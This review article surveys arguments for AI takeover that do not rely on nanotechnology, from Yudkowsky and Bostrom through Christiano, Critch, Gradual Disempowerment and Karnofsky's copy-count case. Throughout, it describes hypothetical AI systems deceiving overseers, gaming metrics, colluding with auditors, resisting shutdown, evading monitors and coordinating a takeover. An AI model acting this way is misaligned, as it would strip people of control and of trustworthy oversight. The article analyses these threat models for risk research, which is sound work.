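# Arguments for AI Takeover That Do Without Nanotechnology, 2019 to 2026

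## The nanotechnology scenario and the jobs it did

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether by force or through a gradual loss of human control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, briefly defines the risk in two parts: advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity, and it might be able to overpower humanity. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and much writing on AI risk asks why developers might end up with one. The argument over nanotechnology is about how software running on computers in a building, where people control the power switch, could gain enough control of the physical world to defeat everyone else.

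For a long time the usual account of AI takeover began with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Takeoff is the passage from today's AI to far more capable AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, examined the part from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tim Urban's 2015 essay on his blog Wait But Why reports that Bostrom described three speeds, fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries), and thought fast the most likely. A fast takeoff could give one system what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. On this view, a system that reached superintelligence even a few days before its nearest rival could suppress all competitors permanently.

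To take over, an AI must turn a lead in intelligence into a lead in physical power, and takeover stories used nanotechnology to explain how. The word usually covers any work on matter between 1 and 100 nanometres, the scale of viruses and large molecules. The stories rely on molecular nanotechnology, a narrower and so far hypothetical kind in which machines build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. Richard Feynman raised the idea of atom-by-atom construction in a 1959 talk, and the engineer Eric Drexler developed it in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

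The most important part of the scenario is that the machines copy themselves. Urban calculates how quickly they could consume all life on Earth if an accident left them copying without end. Living matter holds about 10^45 carbon atoms and one machine might use 10^6 of them, so 10^39 machines would use it all. Starting from one machine, that takes about 130 doublings, or around three and a half hours at 100 seconds each. Drexler told Urban that this "gray goo" story belongs with the zombies. He also told the charity evaluator GiveWell, for its *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, that he envisions something like a programmable factory, desktop-sized or larger, not a universal assembler able to make any possible object. The stories about AI kept the older picture of self-copying machines.

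### The scenario

The best-known version of the scenario appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter he had drafted by August 2006 for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky was a researcher at the institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first argues that people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of clever professors instead of the difference between humans and mice. He says that people who object that intelligence is no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees," when human intelligence produced them.

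In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI with an internet connection solves protein folding well enough to design DNA that codes for proteins with chosen functions. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and ship it by courier, some within 72 hours. It gets one person to mix the vials in a specified setting, through payment, blackmail or deception. The proteins form a crude "wet" machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week after the AI solved protein folding. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do nearly twenty thousand years of thinking in that week.

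He presented this as an example rather than a forecast, calling it "strictly something I am thinking of", and he thought a smarter planner would find a better way or get around any blocked step. His general claim was that an AI would look for what he called rapid infrastructure, some way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. He used molecular nanotechnology as the example because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of precise parts. He added that an AI with this technology would not need robot armies, blackmail or subtle economic coercion, which are roughly the means that later authors returned to.

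Two objections concern the chemistry. A few days of courier deliveries bring very little protein, and turning it into anything that could challenge an army takes laboratories, equipment and time. Self-copying is supposed to answer this, since a small sample is enough if it doubles quickly. The scenario therefore depends on whether such copying is possible and how soon an AI could achieve it. A commenter who devises new arrangements of atoms for a living doubted this in *For FAI*, a LessWrong discussion of whether molecular nanotechnology makes the strongest case for AI risk. Moving individual atoms means working against very large binding energies, and the quantum calculations become rapidly harder with each added particle. The commenter found it hard to believe that only a lack of cleverness stops chemists from building such a machine out of a few bottles of ordinary reagents. If the commenter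 is right, more intelligence might not make this possible in a week, or at all.

Bostrom's version, in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, is more general. He lists six "cognitive superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary from November 2014, sets out with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, to improve itself
- strategizing, to reach distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, to escape control and win support
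- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to create military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, to earn money for the rest

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with one superpower could use it to acquire others. His takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers build a system that helps to improve itself; the system becomes the main force behind its own improvement; it prepares in secret while acting friendly; and it carries out its plan in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Of the superpowers, only technology research leads to nanotechnology, so the framework allows for takeovers that never use it.

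The computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked a premise both authors share, that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis suggested it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. The much larger growth in brains that came before humans brought no such jump in power. The nanotechnology scenario offers a reply of sorts, because it includes a device that would turn intelligence into physical power, but the reply depends on whether the device would work.

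Urban's essay brought the story to a wide audience. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015), who had led MIRI, called Urban's two posts probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Ray Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. The essay's central character is Turry, an AI that a small company builds to write marketing cards that look handwritten. Turry becomes superintelligent, hides this from the engineers, and persuades them to give it an hour of internet access. In that hour it hacks servers, banks and power grids, copies key parts of itself to cloud machines, and tricks hundreds of people into small errands such as taking DNA strands to synthesis laboratories. A month later, self-copying machines cover every square millimetre of the planet and release a poison gas together. Humanity is extinct by the end of the day, and Turry continues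 making cards.

### Five jobs

Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, later listed five things that nanotechnology supplies in stories like this. His *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* (2023) also explains what an AI would risk without each. The table shows his list beside the Turry story.

| Job | In the Turry story | The trouble without it, according to Turchin |
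|---|---|---|
| Concealment | A month of preparation with machines too small to notice | People see an ordinary robot industry going up and attack it before it is ready |
| A sudden strike | Gas from every square metre at the same moment | People have time to retaliate |
| Independence from human labour | Nanoassemblers build solar panels and more Turrys | The AI needs a constant supply of electricity, and destroying the grid puts it in danger |
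| Fast construction | Repeated self-copying within a month | The first AI loses much of its head start |
| Better computing hardware | Copies of Turry made from the Earth's material | The AI sits in a few data centres, open to airstrikes, sabotage, kill-switch codes and power cuts, while other AIs catch up |

An argument for takeover that leaves out nanotechnology has to explain how each of these jobs could be done another way, or show that its conclusion does not require the job. Which jobs are required depends largely on the conclusion. Turchin points out that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, and could kill everyone without robots if it did not mind perishing with them. It needs machines that can sustain themselves only if it is to run the world after humanity is gone. Similarly, concealment and a sudden strike matter if people would fight back on noticing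 the plan, but much less if the AI gains control through steps that people approve one at a time.

Supplying better computers looks like the easiest job to drop. Turchin grants that the first AI must already be mildly superintelligent to design the machines, so better computers would extend a lead it had gained without them. Making the AI independent of human labour looks like the hardest job to drop, at least for any story that ends in extinction, because somebody or something has to mine, weld and replace failed transformers.

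Turchin also explains why the older story met so much disbelief. Many people consider both molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence improbable, and they multiply the two probabilities. A reader who gives each a one-in-five chance, and treats them as independent, gets one in twenty-five before even considering whether the AI would be hostile. The calculation is fair for that particular story, but it is a poor estimate of the chance of takeover in general, which would have to include every route, even those that need only one of the two technologies or neither. A reader who knows only the nanotechnology version has no particular reason to notice the difference.

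### Other routes before 2019

People in the field had noticed it well before 2019. In 2014 Katja Grace, writing for MIRI, posted a *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* on LessWrong. She quoted Yudkowsky's five steps and asked what else an AI might do if it could not solve protein folding and had no DNA laboratory to contact. She wanted ways for an AI on an internet-connected computer to gain control of substantial physical resources, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists would expect within fifteen years, and so with little advanced nanotechnology.

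The replies contained many of the ideas that later authors would develop. One reader proposed that an AI could get rich legally by running a very good business, and found the idea more frightening if the business made arms. Another described a scenario they called recursive computer security breakage, in which the AI exploits a published flaw, searches each captured machine for passwords and signing keys, reaches a developer's workstation at a large software company, and pushes out an update that gives it control of every computer the company supplies. Others suggested blackmail with hidden pathogens, or advice so good that only those who follow it prosper. One commenter linked to eight of their own earlier pieces, including scenarios about a slow and deceptive replacement of the human workforce and about biological warfare.

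Some of the objections were good too. One sceptic asked how a company taking over the world would get past antitrust law, and noted that the US government spends more in a year than the ten largest companies are worth. Another brought up Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly wrecked a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, because being able to wreck them is far short of being able to use them. The sharpest reply was a parody set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone, beats every human calculator, wins the accounts of all the big companies and takes over the world. Its point is that the technology behind an AI tends to reach everybody else as well, so an advantage that looks overwhelming now may be ordinary by the time the AI exists. Bostrom's definition of a superpower avoids this problem by assuming a lead over everyone else combined. The parody is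 a weaker objection to stories in which many AI systems, rather than a single leader, end up in control.

Readers also disagreed about the purpose of the request. Grace had said that concrete routes would help with preparation and that concrete pictures of doom probably motivate people more than abstract arguments do. One reader thought the second reason was the real one and suspected MIRI of wanting a plausible story to convince people with. Another compared this to an exercise in manipulation. People would later have the same suspicion about the arguments that came after 2019.

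People were already discussing the ordinary routes in 2014, five years before the usual starting date for this literature. Most of the 2014 replies, though, are a paragraph long and have no stated premises or probability estimates. Later authors made these routes their main case and argued for them at length, which is a change of emphasis more than a new idea.

### Three senses of "nanotechnology-free"

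A case for takeover can do without nanotechnology in three senses, and a single story may pass in one and fail in another.

- The argument does not mention nanotechnology. Example: the 2014 reply about self-spreading computer break-ins.
- The argument does not depend on nanotechnology. Example: the claim in Turchin's title, that killing everyone requires robots but not necessarily nanotech.
- The argument assumes that nanotechnology is impossible. Example: Turchin's "no-miracle" world, where nanotechnology does not work and no AI has an IQ above 1000.

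A nanotechnology-free argument is one whose conclusion does not depend on molecular nanotechnology, whether or not its author thinks the technology possible. This independence is what matters to someone who doubts Drexler's machines, and it is compatible with thinking them likely; Turchin still calls nanotechnology the best candidate for the job. An argument that never mentions nanotechnology may still depend on it. The break-in story, for example, ends with the AI operating factory robots, and its author does not explain how the factory robots of 2014 could keep an economy running. It is easy to fill such a gap, without noticing, with some unnamed miracle machine.

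Assuming that nanotechnology is impossible is a stricter test, and an author can assume this without believing it. Turchin chose his no-miracle world because most people find it easy to accept. A result from that world probably carries over to one where nanotechnology works, since an AI would have more options there, but so would defenders. Turchin's list of possible defences includes defenders' own nanotechnology and methods for detecting an attacker's.

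Yudkowsky's chapter is hard to classify because its story depends on molecular nanotechnology from the moment the vials are mixed, but the claim it illustrates is broader. The claim is that a fast enough mind will find some rapid way to act on the world, and it explicitly allows for "other rapid infrastructure." Yudkowsky kept telling the nanotechnology version for years.

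## Gradual loss of control: Christiano's influence-seeking systems

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, describes companies, governments and armies giving AI systems much of their work because the systems are useful, before anything goes badly wrong. He thinks failure probably won't look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The post never mentions nanotechnology, and Christiano doesn't have to explain how an AI comes to act in the physical world, because by then people have connected it to factories, bank accounts and police forces.

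Both parts of the post assume that people fail at what Christiano calls intent alignment, building AI that tries to do what its users want. Part I describes a slow loss of control to systems that pursue easily measured goals, and Part II describes a sudden breakdown caused by influence-seeking systems. He expects both problems in the same world and doesn't claim that either idea is new.

### Getting what you measure

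Machine learning mostly works by trying many things and doing more of whatever scores well, so it works best where people can measure success soon after each attempt. In Christiano's example, a campaign that wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick result to learn from. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise someone's wealth on paper than to raise their control over resources. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and machine learning would widen the gap by searching far more strategies than people can.

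People would cope by choosing proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Profit would work as a proxy for value to consumers until the easiest way to raise it was to manipulate consumers, capture regulators or steal. Police forces would reduce complaints, at first by policing better and eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to spend the money, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking it had an effect.

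For a while people would spot these problems and patch them. The patching would then become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would hand it over to trial and error as well, with its own measurable target.

Christiano thinks many people would have a vague sense that something had gone wrong, but no single event need prove it. In his scenario, the measures keep improving because the systems work to improve them, and people do get richer for a while. The forces taking control away from people resemble corporate lobbying, and educated people could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Humans end up still holding offices, shares and votes, but with little influence over what happens.

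One commenter asked why AI should make this worse, given that organisations have always chased what they can measure and that a truly general intelligence ought to manage the harder goals too. Christiano agreed that the weakness isn't a necessary feature of AI, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. So Part I depends on a limitation that could disappear if developers learn to train systems towards aims nobody can score quickly. Part I also doesn't explain why people could never reverse the damage. Christiano later wrote that he counts its catastrophic versions as a form of misaligned power-seeking, because power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent. The case for a permanent loss of control therefore rests mostly on Part II.

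### Systems that seek influence

Influence-seeking is Christiano's term for behaviour that tends to increase a system's own control over resources and events, military force included (a Vox article had taken him to mean social persuasion). Organisms do it, and so do corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to dominate a large system unless something competes with them or suppresses them. The argument that training would produce them, and then fail to remove them, goes like this:

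1. Training tries out an enormous number of policies (learned rules for what to do in each situation) and refines the ones that score well.
2. As AI improves, some of these policies will understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour in order to reach a goal.
3. A policy that aims at influence will score well, because scoring well is a good way to get influence. The score therefore can't separate it from a policy that simply does the job.
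4. Testing for good character runs into the same trouble. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker.
5. Safeguards, which Christiano calls immune systems, work only while they have some advantage in knowledge over the influence-seeker. Once AI systems out-think people, the safeguards have to be AI systems too, and the same argument applies to their training.

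Christiano's argument does not depend on a particular kind of neural network. He thinks influence-seeking systems could arise inside one computer or across a whole economy in which engineers keep adjusting automated companies by trial and error.

At first the influence-seekers gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one fails badly, such as when an automated company disappears with the money, or a police system seizes resources and defends itself against being shut down. People understand the danger in general terms but can't tell how large it is, and the remedies are expensive. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act.

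As long as society could recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems go wrong at about the same time, an influence-seeker does best by behaving well, since people would correct it if it didn't. Once society could no longer recover, it may do better by competing for control of whatever is left after a crash. Christiano expects the crash to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, and the shock grows as other systems face conditions unlike those of their training and frightened people make further mistakes. Unlike after an ordinary disaster, people trying to rebuild would share the world with powerful systems that they probably could not get rid of.

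Humans could also lose control without a crash. As police, bureaucracies and armies become more automated, leaders could come to depend on machinery they don't understand, until one day a general gives an order and nobody carries it out. Any attempt to respond would depend on the same machinery. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a civilian version, in which a very rich person gives instructions to subordinates, nothing happens, and the person never finds out whom to hold accountable. He called this gradual loss of control his default picture, partly because he didn't expect people to push back very hard. If they did, he thought it would look more like an outbreak of violent conflict.

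This account assumes that AI is widely used before the trouble starts. Christiano says that with a fast enough takeoff his expectations move back towards the caricature, because the same basic problems would then occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world. The AI would again have to gain physical power on its own, and Part II does not explain how it could.

### One police system, step by step

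Christiano's remarks about law enforcement are scattered through both parts of the post. Combined and filled out a little, they make a single story about a city that automates its police. The last column of the table shows what the Turry story used at the same point.

| Step | What happens | Ordinary resource | In the Turry story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The city buys a system to cut complaints and reported crime | A contract and public approval | An hour of internet access and tricked couriers |
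| Concealment | The system discourages complaints, and the figures improve | Official records, which the system itself keeps | Machines too small to notice |
| Oversight | The city adds an automated auditor, which also learns to produce good figures | The auditor's favourable reports | Engineers who believe the AI is harmless |
| Growth | Other cities buy the same system, with drones, cameras and automated dispatch | Equipment that taxpayers fund | Self-copying machines |
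| Strike | A cyberattack disrupts several cities, and many systems stop following instructions together | Confusion that somebody else created | Poison gas everywhere at once |
| Control | The mayors order a shutdown, and the order goes through automated dispatch | The chain of command | Nobody is left to object |

The argument depends most on the growth step, which is also the easiest to doubt. People still charge the drones and replace their parts, so a mayor whose orders go unanswered could stop paying the mechanics or send someone to cut the power. A national army could retake one city, or ten. The scenario becomes a takeover only if the army, the power companies and the repair firms have also automated and all fail in the same period, which one cyberattack is unlikely to cause.

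One reader who returned to *What failure looks like* for a concrete account of this stage found it vague and reasonably lowered their credence in the scenario. The post doesn't specify whether the failure becomes irreversible when AI systems control armies or earlier, when they control basic infrastructure. It also doesn't explain how well the systems must cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. The vagueness was partly deliberate, since Christiano thought any precise vision of catastrophe was bound to be highly unlikely.

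### Testing the premises

The argument needs influence-seeking policies to be fairly common, but Christiano says he doesn't know how common they would be. He is worried because many different goals make influence useful, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. He is reassured because training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its training score. But if it reached that level with an imperfect idea of the intended goal, a slight increase in influence-seeking would raise its score as much as a slight improvement in its understanding of the goal. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to avoid it.

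One commenter cited a video of an AI that plays a boat-racing game and endlessly collects power-ups without finishing the race. The commenter argued that if performing as intended were the best route to influence, the boat should have finished the race to win its designers' trust. Christiano replied that he worries less about systems that reason from a goal to a need for influence than about influence-seeking patterns that arise by chance and are then favoured by selection. Another commenter suggested that such patterns might use more computation than honest ones, in which case penalising computation during training would remove some of them. Only experiments can show how much these points matter. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano put the plausibility of conclusions like his at "tens of percent" and said that if the problems are real, clear experimental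 evidence will probably come in advance.

Another premise is that influence-seekers would welcome a catastrophe. A commenter argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose, so they should police one another. Society might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Someone replied by citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders turned on the state at roughly the same time without any strong agreement. The commenter then narrowed the question to how much power each system holds. Cooperation among enough of them looks difficult if each is about as powerful as a company, but fairly easy if each is about as powerful as a country.

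Christiano's talk answers the objection more fully. He agrees that one misbehaving system isn't generally a problem, because the others would oppose it or alert people. His concern is that the most advanced systems may share a flaw and will all face the same choice. Trying to take over makes sense for each of them only if the others will try too, so there are two stable situations, much as before a coup. Either every system behaves because the rest would defeat it, or they all try to take over because each expects the rest to join in. A war could cause a shift from the first situation to the second, and so could a few systems acting strangely enough that others conclude human control is slipping. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer defectors are needed to cause the shift.

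Punishing small misdeeds doesn't clearly help. A system that loses reward for every petty offence may learn to behave, or it may learn to offend only when nobody can correct it afterwards, and Christiano doesn't know which it would learn. Much of this depends on the systems sharing a flaw, which would be less likely if ten companies used quite different training methods than if they all used the same one.

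Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, doubted in the comments that the halfway condition of Part I would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media that maximises clicks, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. He could also imagine a patchwork, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's remain under human control. Another commenter objected that partly aligned AI can safely help with alignment only if people can check its work, and if they could check it, supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place. Christiano agreed that the halfway stage might be short, perhaps about a year. His median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he offered his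 scenario as the most likely form of failure if they didn't.

### Two stories from 2021

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) also ends badly, but without influence-seeking systems. AI systems run factories, shipping and construction, and they help the Pentagon decide what to buy. People can no longer judge a factory design or a war plan on its merits, so they judge by results. At first, they can see when this goes wrong. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to fake a great quarter. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after corrupting the city's communications so that everything appears fine.

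People fix each problem by adding checks and penalising any system that a later check exposes. They audit the auditors, watch cities by satellite and install a hundred more cameras. This works, but it also trains every system to make sure that no check ever finds a problem. Machines build the cameras, and defence contractors run without staff. Eventually the checks fail completely and no report shows it. Machines break into the sensors, seize the data centres and stop or kill the people who try to intervene, using only equipment that people bought to keep themselves safe.

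Christiano wrote this story as a scenario, not a forecast, in which alignment is somewhat harder and society more competent than he expects. One of the features he considers least realistic is that every system ends up caring about how things look to its overseers. The story takes place over about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought slower change would be much less dangerous, mostly because people would have time to work on the problem.

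A week earlier, Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, had published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors share the world. In his main story, the Production Web, companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another in digital currencies that regulators can't follow, and they flood the world with cheap goods. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are sure that the companies don't serve humanity, they depend on them too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

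Critch retells the Production Web story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to avoid falling behind, and the outcome is the same each time. He calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps going whoever carries out each step. For example, a group walking to a restaurant still arrives even if different people take the lead and someone wanders off and comes back. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going, so correcting one company or one AI system may achieve very little.

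A commenter objected that a firm with well-aligned AI could automate just as fully and trade just as fast, and asked when it would start using its resources against its own shareholders. The question does not arise in Christiano's story. When someone asked which parts of it were misaligned, he answered that every machine was, and that the story was not about helpful machines whose interactions went wrong. Critch thinks interactions can be the problem, and recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as aligning individual systems.

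Critch also tells a fast version, in which software organisations spend a year making themselves popular with free houses and then cover the planet with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. If they all kept running, their number would grow sixfold daily, and one factory would become thirteen billion in thirteen days, nearly one for every hectare of land on Earth. Critch compares this to gray goo and takes no position on the speed. The fast version has no molecular machines, but unlike the slow version it depends on factories that copy themselves at a rate no real factory approaches, so a reader who doubts Drexler's assemblers has little reason to find the fast version easier to believe.

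### Disempowerment without power-seeking

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that steady improvement in AI could permanently disempower humanity without a sudden jump in capability or coordinated power-seeking. They also argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems openly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to run, and they think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and wages have taken about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI did the work, money would stop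 flowing mainly to workers, and consumers would lose the income that gives companies a reason to serve them.

States follow the same pattern. Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this need helped produce schools and political rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to states that live on oil, and proposes taxing AI use while governments still have a reason to do so. The comparison is rough, since the paper wrongly describes most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Wealthy citizens with little say in their government would fit the argument better.

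The part about culture is the least familiar. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves would remove this limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies profiting from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to use one of these systems to repair another, for instance by passing laws to protect wages. They distinguish relative disempowerment, where people live comfortably but have less and less control, from absolute disempowerment, where people can't secure basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The outcome becomes potentially fatal only with the step from relative to absolute, which is much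 more speculative than the account of falling wages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an earlier stage that looks easier to observe. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win while their output drifts away from what their human members value, important work will reflect human values less, even though humans still do it.

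A peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper and said he knew of no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

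### Who would actually lose power?

The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that AI could end human wages. It argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, cheap copying would push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them at more than half and give people the money. Human customers would still decide which culture sells. The critic agrees that governments might stop caring about ordinary citizens, but finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also lose power, when truthful, superintelligent advisers could warn them. The critic guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned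 AI.

If that is right, a tiny human elite would probably end up in charge of everything. That would be terrible for nearly everyone, but it would not be an AI takeover, because people would still control humanity's future.

Kulveit replied that well-aligned AI, in the ordinary sense of AI that does what its developer wants and approves, would not prevent the problem. A government's AI systems would serve the government as an institution, and the person at the top would end up approving whatever the systems produced. If the systems were loyal to a president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. He also thought money was a weak defence, because anonymous accounts run by people with almost no economic power influence what Elon Musk believes, and culture shapes what customers want. A co-author added that leaders might knowingly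 accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI takes over afterwards. That is a better answer to the point about truthful advisers, since good advice doesn't help someone who doesn't care about the distant future.

The paper's side did less well in the disagreement over capital. Its defenders pointed out that most Americans and Canadians have no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies, and that people who lose their savings can earn them back only as long as work still pays. The critics answered that the legal barriers apply at least as strongly to AI systems as to people, and that these barriers would make a few investors very rich without giving AI an advantage over humans who have AI assistance.

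The critic's most useful point is that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger only if AI is partly aligned. Badly misaligned systems would pose the familiar danger of AI seeking power, and very well aligned systems would help to prevent disempowerment. Partial alignment might not last, because people would set millions of fast AI researchers to work on alignment while disempowerment was under way. The critic still constructed a scenario that seemed more convincing than expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and firms do better with AI that is slightly unfaithful to its users. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that an AI's own projects deserve resources. Those who object deploy less AI and become a shrinking minority.

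A gradual problem also gives people time to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence and that they permanently lose every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on AI doesn't establish either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also commonly assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A long enough interruption would leave institutions still relying on human labour. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by one of the paper's co-authors, describes thoughtful people who engage with other arguments about AI risk but show surprisingly consistent barriers to this one. That may be true of some readers, but it doesn't answer the objection about capital.

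Kulveit's favourite illustration of gradually losing power was the British crown. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how they spend the money. A commenter recounted how Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and the American colonies broke away by force. After Louis XVI's execution in France, British kings gave up their remaining power more or less peacefully. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be AI systems taking over some countries violently, and the rest then surrendering without a fight.

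## Numbers and speed: Karnofsky's case that human-level AI is enough

Christiano's systems gain power because people hand it to them over many years. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and was then helping to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems would win if they attacked humanity. His blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, June 2022) argues that they could. By defeat he means that people could all end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. He briefly covers Bostrom's cognitive superpowers, and a footnote points to the nanotechnology part of Urban's essay, but he says the danger doesn't rely on either. AI systems no more capable than skilled people would be enough if there were a great many of them. He defended the same claim in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* by Wiblin and Harris (2023).

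### The premises

Karnofsky leaves motive for other essays. He asks readers to suppose that people, for some strange reason, keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and then works out what would happen:

1. Around 2036, a developer trains an AI that can do more or less anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. Running this AI costs far less than training it.
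3. The computing power that trained it could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
4. The copies do highly paid work and rent more computers with the money. They also find ways to run more copies on the same machines, so their number could reach billions.
5. These copies and other AI systems around the world act together against people.
6. They get hold of computers that people can't switch off, and from there they gather enough allies, robots and weapons to overpower everyone else.

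Karnofsky assumes the common purpose in step 5 without arguing for it, so his conclusion is conditional and gives no probability of a takeover. He thinks the burden should still fall on anyone building such an AI to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous, because few things could end civilisation if they tried. That is a reasonable demand, but how worried to be depends on how likely an attack is.

Some people ask how software without a body could hurt anyone. Karnofsky asks them to imagine a huge and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming. The comparison answers the objection about bodies well, but it gives the attackers one unfair advantage, because nobody on Earth could shut them down, as people might be able to do with AI.

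Step 1 looks much less remote than it did in 2022, though current AI systems still need people to direct them. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could manage work of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). But Anthropic says its AI isn't fully autonomous in any area of research and development that the company measures, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (September 2026).

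### The copy-year sum

Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing power human-level AI would need by comparison with biological brains. He assumed that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second to work like a person. The computing power used in training would therefore be enough to run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy running for one year.

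Running a copy of a model takes far less computing power than training the model, because training passes trillions of words through it, while a copy at work handles a few words a second. At six words a second, about the speed of human thought, a copy would need roughly 50,000 years to process ten trillion words.

Three hundred million is over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, and over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces. But it is only about 6 per cent of the world's five billion people of working age. Karnofsky's conclusion refers to an AI population similar in size to the human one, so he needs the growth in step 4 as well as the initial 300 million.

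The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review of such estimates, gives 100 days as a common length. If Karnofsky's training run lasted 100 days, the computers used for it could run more than a billion copies at once.

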